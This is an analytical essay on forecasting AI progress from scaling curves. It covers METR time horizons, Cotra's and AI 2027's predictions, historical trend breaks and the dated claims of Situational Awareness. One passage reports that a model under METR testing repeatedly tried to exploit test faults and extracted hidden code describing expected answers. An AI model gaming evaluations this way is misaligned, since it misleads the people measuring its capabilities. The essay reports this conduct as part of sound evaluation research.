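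This could explain part of the rapid growth since 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and leading models passed 30 minutes by the end of that year, so the 89-day line begins in the easy stretch. But it can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which was entirely above that stretch. The horizon grew from one hour to about 12, doubling about every 97 days.

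### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In mid-January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50% horizon for that year. By early March she thought her forecast was clearly too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

The plain extrapolation she could have drawn in January had the same problem. Opus 4.5's published horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. If that doubled every 196 days, it would reach 6.2 hours in early February and 20 hours by the end of the year. If it doubled every 109 days, it would reach 7.7 hours and 62 hours. Both February figures are well below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6, though METR's interval for that model is wide enough to include them. By autumn the 196-day forecast was clearly wrong, since Astra had already reached about twice its December figure. The 109-day forecast may still prove close.

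Cotra also made ten predictions without using a curve. In each of five areas, she named an easier task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with a 20% chance. In August she scored them early, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | match a strong player of *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
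| Logistics | organise a child's birthday party: unclear | organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute film: close | make a film fit for a festival: not done |
| Making games | make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | make a very good long text game: not done |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

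If Cotra's percentages are well judged, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August, with more than four months left, it had done two or three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, although some people whose views she respects had told her in January that she was too optimistic. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI systems.

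Her judgement erred in the same direction as the curve, but by less in the areas that METR doesn't measure. AI progressed much faster in mathematics than she predicted, but roughly as fast as she predicted in logistics and video. A forecaster with only METR's graph would have had no basis for predicting that difference.

### The steeper curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumes growth faster than exponential. Each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If the first takes $D$ days and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

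$$D\,(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\frac{D}{1-r}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the first doubling takes 200 days and each one after it is 5% shorter than the last. The horizon would then become infinite after 4,000 days, or about 11 years. At 10% this would take 5.5 years, and at 15% it would take 3.7. A small change in the percentage therefore moves the date by years, and such a change is hard to detect in a few noisy data points.

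In a 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, one of the original paper's main authors accepts that growth in time horizons should eventually become faster than exponential, because AI that could do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon. But in the AI Futures Project's later model, changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier can move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set that parameter. METR had compared an exponential with a hyperbola, a type of faster-than-exponential curve, on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

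Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, for November 2026, the scenario's curve predicted AI could do tasks that take people months. A steady doubling every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted about 8 hours. METR's figure was about 40 hours, which is a little over two doublings above the steady forecast and, if "months" means at least two, about three doublings below the scenario's. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were right that the pace would increase, but they expected too large an increase.

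They graded the scenario themselves in early 2026. For each measurable prediction about 2025, they compared the real rate of change with the scenario's, then combined the results into an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of their 15 predictions concerned compute. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

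At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for full coding automation at the time was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both had moved their dates later during 2025.

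By November 2026, Kokotajlo again expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His date had moved about two years later and back again within roughly eighteen months. Frequent revision is reasonable when new evidence keeps arriving, but it leaves later graders several dates to choose from, as with Moravec.

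### Objections to the measure

METR has few long tasks. The January 2026 set had 31 that take eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee thought in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, since Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

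METR usually replies that the slope matters more than any single point. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so random errors in their lengths barely change the doubling time. This argument works well for the long-run trend but less well for the recent one. In the January note, the METR researcher reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that if METR systematically misjudges the length of its long tasks, it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

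In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The choice of people makes a large difference. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some tasks from METR's own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. But fast growth limits how far a constant error shifts a forecast date, as it does for a wrong threshold. If every horizon is ten times too long, the corrected date is almost two years later if horizons double every 207 days, and ten months later if they double every 89 days.

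In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus questions whether human time should be used to measure difficulty at all. Across METR's tasks, human time is a fairly good predictor of how often models succeed. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian describe supports part of his criticism, because a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a two-minute one.

A success rate of 50% is also too low for much practical work. Horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter, though they have doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models success as decaying with task length. If the success rate halved with every extra 12 hours a task takes a human, the horizon would be 3.9 hours at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%. METR can't check the 99% figure. The note estimates that doing so would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost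 none of them faulty.

The tasks are tidier than most work. A computer can score them, they involve no other people, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the lengths of the horizons varied widely. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

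Models can also cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model tried to exploit faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same tools, according to METR's summary (2026). In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR said the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. A forecaster who uses the figure therefore relies on METR's decision about whether to count a cheating run as a failure.

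### From task length to automated research

In the most dramatic forecasts, a long horizon is a sign that AI can soon do AI research without people. METR explains in its note why this doesn't follow directly. To test the inference, someone would have to measure the time researchers spend instructing a model, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work. Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily halve that time, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways.

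OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents succeeded on real research tasks within the company. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these figures into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The estimate is rough because it uses only two data points for each month, but it suggests that AI was also improving quickly at real research work, from a level far below METR's 40 hours.

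At an 80% success rate, by contrast, the same calculation shows hardly any growth, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although it extends the curve well below the task lengths in the data. Naam uses another method, adjusting for ambiguous and impossible tasks, and gets 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. He finds that estimates extending METR's trend at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times too long. Some of this gap was predictable, because people who know a project well may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, but even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three or four times too long.

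Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

METR has been moving to other measures. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November it published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest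 models were nonetheless "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may have no curve to extrapolate for the part of research that matters most.

METR also tried to measure the effect on research directly. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In November they estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a range of 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of help from AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If both figures are roughly right, a large gain in individual output produced a much smaller gain in the pace of progress.

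This assessment, more than the horizon graph, prompted the new wave of forecasts with early dates. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why people had needed METR's report to change their minds. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

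## Trends that changed course: clock speed, training compute and model size

METR's time horizons grew faster than the trend of early 2025, so forecasts that extended that trend were too low. Other trends slowed or stopped after people had based forecasts on them. A trend break is a lasting change in a growth rate that forecasters had been extrapolating. Four well-known trend breaks involve processor clock speed, the compute used to train the largest AI models, the number of parameters in those models, and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

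### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to one gigahertz in 2000, doubling every two years. Ten more years at that rate would give about 30 gigahertz, and in 2002 Patrick Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, said the company was on track for 30-gigahertz chips by 2010. The chip industry's joint roadmap of 2001 assumed a slowdown and projected 11.5 gigahertz for 2010. But Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004 and cancelled a 4-gigahertz version that autumn. The fastest desktop processors of 2010 ran at under 4 gigahertz, about a third of the speed the roadmap had projected.

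The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses as it switches is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it takes to switch, per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 70%. The capacitance also falls to 70%, and they can lower the voltage to 70% and raise the clock speed by 43%. Each transistor then uses 49% of the power and takes up 49% of the area, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling.

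By about 2005, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage can't fall, each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit in the same space, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

Transistors kept shrinking, and chip makers used the additional transistors to put several processors on each chip. Forecasts that extrapolated transistor counts, or the price of computing as Moravec's did, were still good. Clock speed and transistor counts had risen together for decades, so forecasters had little reason, based on the data, to prefer one to the other.

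### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Its graph ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit this growth, but thought it could last several more years because new chips were coming and companies could move chips from running models to training them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US House committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology.

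AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 88 months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. By then, the trend would have given

$$1.6\times10^{23}\times 2^{88/3.4}\approx 10^{31}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that xAI's next model, Grok 4, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The calculation behind that figure implies about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of about 28,000. Brockman's five years ended in mid-2023, when GPT-4 was the newest GPT model. The trend gives 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP for that date. If GPT-4 took a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, the usual step between generations, the trend was already about 5,000 times too high.

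In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) warned within two months that the trend would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run had to rise almost tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of national output. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Correcting a small error in Carey's formula shortens these times by up to six months. With much cheaper specialised chips, the trend might last ten years. At the prices Carey assumed, a run of 10³¹ FLOP in 2025 would have cost at least $9 trillion, nearly a third of US annual output.

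These were upper limits, and growth stopped well before companies reached them. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* noted that people usually took the growth in training compute as a sign that very capable systems would come sooner, but that it could just as easily support the opposite view. For example, if recent progress had depended on compute growing at a rate that nobody could afford for long, progress might slow when that growth did.

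Later datasets showed much slower growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a figure of four- to fivefold a year. Compute for language models grew faster, by up to ninefold a year, until they caught up with the largest models of other kinds in 2020, and then slowed to about fivefold. The table extends several rates to February 2025.

| Growth rate | Starting model | Forecast in FLOP | Compared with Grok 3 |
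|---|---|---|---|
| doubling every 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 10³¹ | 28,000 times too high |
| 4.5-fold a year | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 10²⁸ | 28 times too high |
| 4.5-fold a year | GPT-3, 2020 | 4 × 10²⁶ | about right |
| doubling every two years | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 170 times too low |

The third row is accurate partly because Epoch AI fitted the rate to data up to May 2024. The second row is too high because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. It used 24 times as much compute as the next largest system in OpenAI's worked examples, a translation model.

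The two-year doubling in the last row also comes from OpenAI, which found in an addendum that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, before much faster growth began. The 3.4-month trend was therefore only about six years old and had started with a break from the earlier trend.

### Models with 100 trillion parameters

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in June 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion the next year, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. At that rate, model size doubled every 2.2 months and would have reached 100 trillion parameters in early 2022. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, based on his conversations with OpenAI, though he expected the model to take several years. The number spread widely online, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed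 it in January 2023.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but no leading model whose size is public has close to 100 trillion parameters. The number of parameters also became a poor guide to ability. PaLM, a Google model from April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, scores 114.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. Llama 3-8B, which Meta released two years later with 8 billion parameters, scores 116.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two models are roughly equal.

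The main cause was the Chinchilla result, which favoured smaller models trained on more text. With GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of text, a model with 100 trillion parameters would take

$$6\times10^{14}\times3\times10^{11}=1.8\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At GPT-3's cost per FLOP, that is about $2.6 billion, which was far too much in 2021. But Grok 3 took about twice as much compute, so a company could have trained such a model by 2025. With the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla's results suggest, the same model would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 3,000 times as much as Grok 3. At that ratio, a developer with Grok 3's compute would choose about 1.7 trillion parameters.

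Large models are also expensive to run, because each answer uses their parameters again. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, lists the launch price of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as 15 times that of GPT-4o for input text and ten times for output text. Developers found ways to use only some of a model's parameters for each token, so the parameter count alone no longer shows how much computation a model does. Someone extending the old curve would now have to decide which parameters to count.

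### Pretraining in 2024 and 2025

Up to GPT-4, each new GPT model used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the next large models were improving less than their developers had hoped. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, using about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

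GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Continuing it would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. Headlines had already declared that scaling was dead. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* reports that some people moved their forecasts for advanced AI to later dates, but argues that a modest release did not mean that progress had stalled.

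GPT-4.5 was about as good as its pretraining compute would suggest. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* measured how benchmark scores rose with compute across eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months of each other, and used that relationship to project from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the projection. It also scored 137.6 on the ECI, up from GPT-4's 126.2 two years earlier. That gain of 5.8 points a year is close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models of this kind.

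It disappointed people because another method was already producing better results. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had scored 142.7. It was a reasoning model, meaning its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models perform better with extra compute, both in post-training, the stage after pretraining, and when answering users.

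According to Epoch AI, this was attractive to OpenAI because, with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, which for most language models had been about a hundred times larger. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who spent $2 million on post-training could cut the pretraining bill from $200 million to $20 million and get a model just as good. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had.

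GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, 12 points above GPT-4.5, less than six months later. People who took the trouble with pretraining as a sign that AI progress in general was slowing were therefore wrong, though they were right that a pretraining run ten times larger was no longer the best use of the money. Although the final run was smaller, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

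The break made compute forecasts less useful even when accurate. The largest training runs still grew about fivefold a year, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Forecasters now also need to follow the compute used to run models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

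### A trend that sped up

Epoch AI looked for a change in the ECI's growth rate by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, though its own figures give 85%.

Extending the earlier line from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127 in April 2024 would have given a forecast of about 141 for November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, a level the line would not have reached until mid-2027. Nobody made this forecast at the time, because Epoch AI built the index later.

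The analysis uses only 17 record-setting models, so the size of the change is uncertain. The 90% range is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Reasoning models, the usual explanation, could still be the cause, even though OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, just after that range ends. The analysis fits two lines that must meet, so it can't show a sudden jump, and a jump in September would shift the estimated bend to an earlier date.

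Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data, and the separate lines did best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

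The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning suits these fields because a computer can check answers automatically, so other abilities may not have improved as fast. *General capability* adds that equal steps on the index are not necessarily equal gains in ability, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

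### How wide a forecast's range should be

The best general evidence on how extrapolations go wrong comes from outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. They treated each past year as the present, forecast later costs by extending the average change of the previous five years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

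In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. A forecast can therefore be wrong because of shocks that come later, and because past shocks gave the forecaster the wrong growth rate. The expected squared error is

$$\Xi(\tau)=\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of the forecast in years and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The error is in units of $K$, the typical size of a yearly shock. The term $\tau$ comes from new shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more in longer forecasts. Solar panels have a $K$ of about 0.15, or 15% a year. The table shows the typical error for such a technology, as the factor by which its cost may turn out higher or lower than the forecast.

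| Length of forecast | 5 years of data | 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 years | 8.3 | 2.9 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts, because a shock tends to be followed by another in the same direction. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. Their data contain trend breaks, but not enough to make forecasting useless. Even their ranges may be somewhat narrow, because they excluded 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their whole history, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known to do.

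They also found that faster trends are less steady. Their data suggest a $K$ of about 1 for something that grows tenfold a year, though none of their technologies improved nearly that fast. For a forecast 7.3 years ahead based on five years of data, the typical error for OpenAI's compute trend is then a factor of about 330. A range of two typical errors in each direction would have run from 9 × 10²⁵ to 10³⁶ FLOP for 2025. Grok 3 falls just inside it, but such a range is too wide to plan with. OpenAI gave no range, only a general warning that past trends can't show how long growth will last.

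METR gave an 80% confidence range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for month-long tasks, but the range did not account for possible changes in the trend. Applying Farmer and Lafond's method to six years of METR data gives an 80% range of roughly mid-2027 to mid-2031. This range is about twice as wide and includes late 2027, the date METR's later measurements suggest.

Some forecasters gave much wider ranges. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* predicted that the cost of the most expensive training run would reach $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062. It assumed that costs would grow by 26% to 100% a year. But Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found growth of about 180% a year for the largest models. If that rate continued from the forecast's starting point of $380 million in 2025, costs would reach $233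 billion in 2031, before the range begins. Even the wide range of dates would miss this because the assumed growth rates were too low. Cotra's fixed rates of algorithmic progress were also too low.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that assume steady yearly improvement with forecasts based on total production. When one was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong by a similar amount in the same direction, so a second extrapolation method is not much of a check on the first.

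Farmer and Lafond recommend that forecasters use expert opinion alongside curves, not in place of them. They note that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The main advantage they claim for their own method is that its users know how large its errors usually are.

### Seeing a break in advance

Engineers foresaw the clock-speed limit. In 2001, a year before he forecast 30 gigahertz, Gelsinger warned a chip conference that processors would soon produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor if the trends continued. He evidently expected engineers to solve the problem, as they had solved earlier ones. Moravec had been right to trust engineers when others predicted that computing would stop getting cheaper, so forecasters who knew of a physical limit still had to judge whether engineers would get around it.

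Carey's calculation of a cost limit correctly ruled out the 3.4-month doubling for 2025, using only prices and budgets publicly available in 2018. It couldn't show that growth would pause almost immediately, because companies can stop spending long before they run out of money.

Cost ruled out a model of 100 trillion parameters in 2022 but not in 2025. The forecast failed permanently because of a discovery about how to divide compute between model size and training data, which forecasters couldn't have predicted from budgets.

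The difficulties with pretraining were partly foreseeable. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that limits on spending, energy, land and construction would slow the growth of training, and that most later gains would come from better software. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, later said that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to use several. The forecast was right about the growing importance of software, but the change came one model earlier than predicted, largely because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

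The acceleration was harder to foresee, because no budget or physical limit points to a faster trend. The best clue was that post-training took only about 1% of the compute, which left room to increase it a hundredfold without doubling the total, though someone still had to find a way to use that room. The limited room also restricts how long the fastest growth can last. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to slow within about a year, and OpenAI to return to larger training runs. The index showed no slowdown up to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5.

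## Scaling curves in promotion: Situational Awareness and company claims

Companies that sell AI or computer chips also cite scaling curves, and they earn more if customers and investors believe the curves will continue. Outsiders might be able to tell a forecast from an advertisement by checking the trend against later data, but only if the trend measures what the company is making claims about.

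The best-known case is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. In its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He writes that taking this possibility seriously requires only extending straight lines.

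### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and forecasts how many more will be added by the end of 2027. He expects physical compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithmic progress to add another half.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
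|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 orders | 2–3 orders |
| Algorithmic progress | 1–2 orders | 1–3 orders |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 orders | 3–6 orders, best guess 5 |
| School level | preschooler to smart high-schooler | smart high-schooler to expert researcher |

Together these rates multiply effective compute tenfold a year, much faster than Cotra assumed in 2020. That is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 10.7-fold, but Aschenbrenner took his rates largely from Epoch AI's data, so the later estimate is not an independent check.

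Aschenbrenner adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem in steps or operating a computer. He thinks these gains are about as large as those from the other two sources, but he can't convert them into orders of magnitude and leaves them off his main graph. His forecast still depends on them, because they would turn a chatbot into something like a colleague.

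Aschenbrenner also explains why he expects AGI this decade. He once thought it arrogant to single out the 2020s, but decided that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. He estimates that developers will add more than ten orders of magnitude this decade and then slow down, because spending can rise from a million dollars to a trillion only once. If that growth covers most of the plausible thresholds for AGI, then AGI will probably arrive this decade. He accepts that if it doesn't arrive within five to ten years, it may be a long way off, so a long delay would count against his forecast.

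### What the school levels add

The curve supports a claim about effective compute, but it doesn't show that another five orders of magnitude will improve AI as much as the last five did, or that an equal improvement would bring AI to the level of a researcher. Both ideas come from comparing models to students at different school levels. Aschenbrenner calls comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", yet he uses this one to judge how capable AI will be at the end of the trend line. A critique in Lawfare lists the claim that GPT-4 matches a bright high-schooler as his first "leap of faith".

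A different scale leads to a different conclusion. On METR's measure, GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of two seconds and GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, one of about six minutes. That is a 180-fold gain, and repeating it gives

$$180\times 6\ \text{minutes}=18\ \text{hours}$$

or a little over two working days. AI reached that level in 2026, more than a year before his deadline, when GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours. So on METR's scale AI has already made the second jump, but METR still found models poor at the parts of research that need judgement. The school scale makes the jump end at an expert researcher, and nobody has measured AI on it.

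Aschenbrenner predicted large gains from letting models think for longer, one of his better predictions and one that didn't come from his main curve. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to correct their own mistakes. To estimate the gain, he used a 2021 result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more compute for thinking would be worth about three orders of magnitude more training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months after Situational Awareness appeared. He had recently worked there, so he may have relied on knowledge of its research.

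One example in *Situational Awareness* counts against its advice to trust trend lines. It treats the MATH paper's warning that larger models alone would not solve the benchmark as a typical failure of scepticism. But Hendrycks and colleagues based this warning on extending a scaling curve, which did worse than the human forecasters.

### How the dated claims did

In a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner extends the trend lines to money and electricity. Several of the dates in his forecasts have now passed.

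| Claim | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows about threefold a year | to 2027 | on course in July 2025 |
| Yearly AI investment reaches about $500 billion | 2026 | too low, probably by half or more |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches $10 billion a year | late 2024 or early 2025 | a few months late |
| One large technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | mid-2026 | probably false |
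| AI matches experts with doctorates on GPQA, a science test | "next generation or two" | true within the year |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher | 2027 | not yet due |

The range Situational Awareness gives for GPT-4's training compute implies that the largest training run by July 2025 would use between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute stayed on trend, but the leading models improved mostly in other ways.

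*Situational Awareness* underestimated AI investment. It projected that the total would double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to over $1 trillion by 2027. Epoch AI describes AI capital spending as already approaching $1 trillion. *AI's $1.5T Question*, by the investor David Cahn, gives $1.5 trillion, but Cahn gets this figure by doubling Nvidia's projected sales rate for the end of the year, so it reflects the pace of spending at that point rather than the total for a completed year.

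Aschenbrenner's revenue forecasts started from two data points, OpenAI's annualised revenue of $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. If revenue had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached $10 billion in April 2025, and OpenAI announced that June that it had reached that figure. Aschenbrenner then applied the same doubling time to a different kind of company and concluded that a firm such as Google or Microsoft could earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. In 2026 Epoch AI considered a scenario in which frontier AI revenue tripled again and passed $300 billion within a year, which implies that the leading developers' combined revenue was then roughly $100 billion. Cahn mentions a rumoured $60 billion for Anthropic, which is not one of the established giants Aschenbrenner had in mind.

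Experts with doctorates in the relevant field score about 80% on GPQA, a set of test questions. The best model scored about 60% when Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI reported 88% for its o3 model in December 2024.

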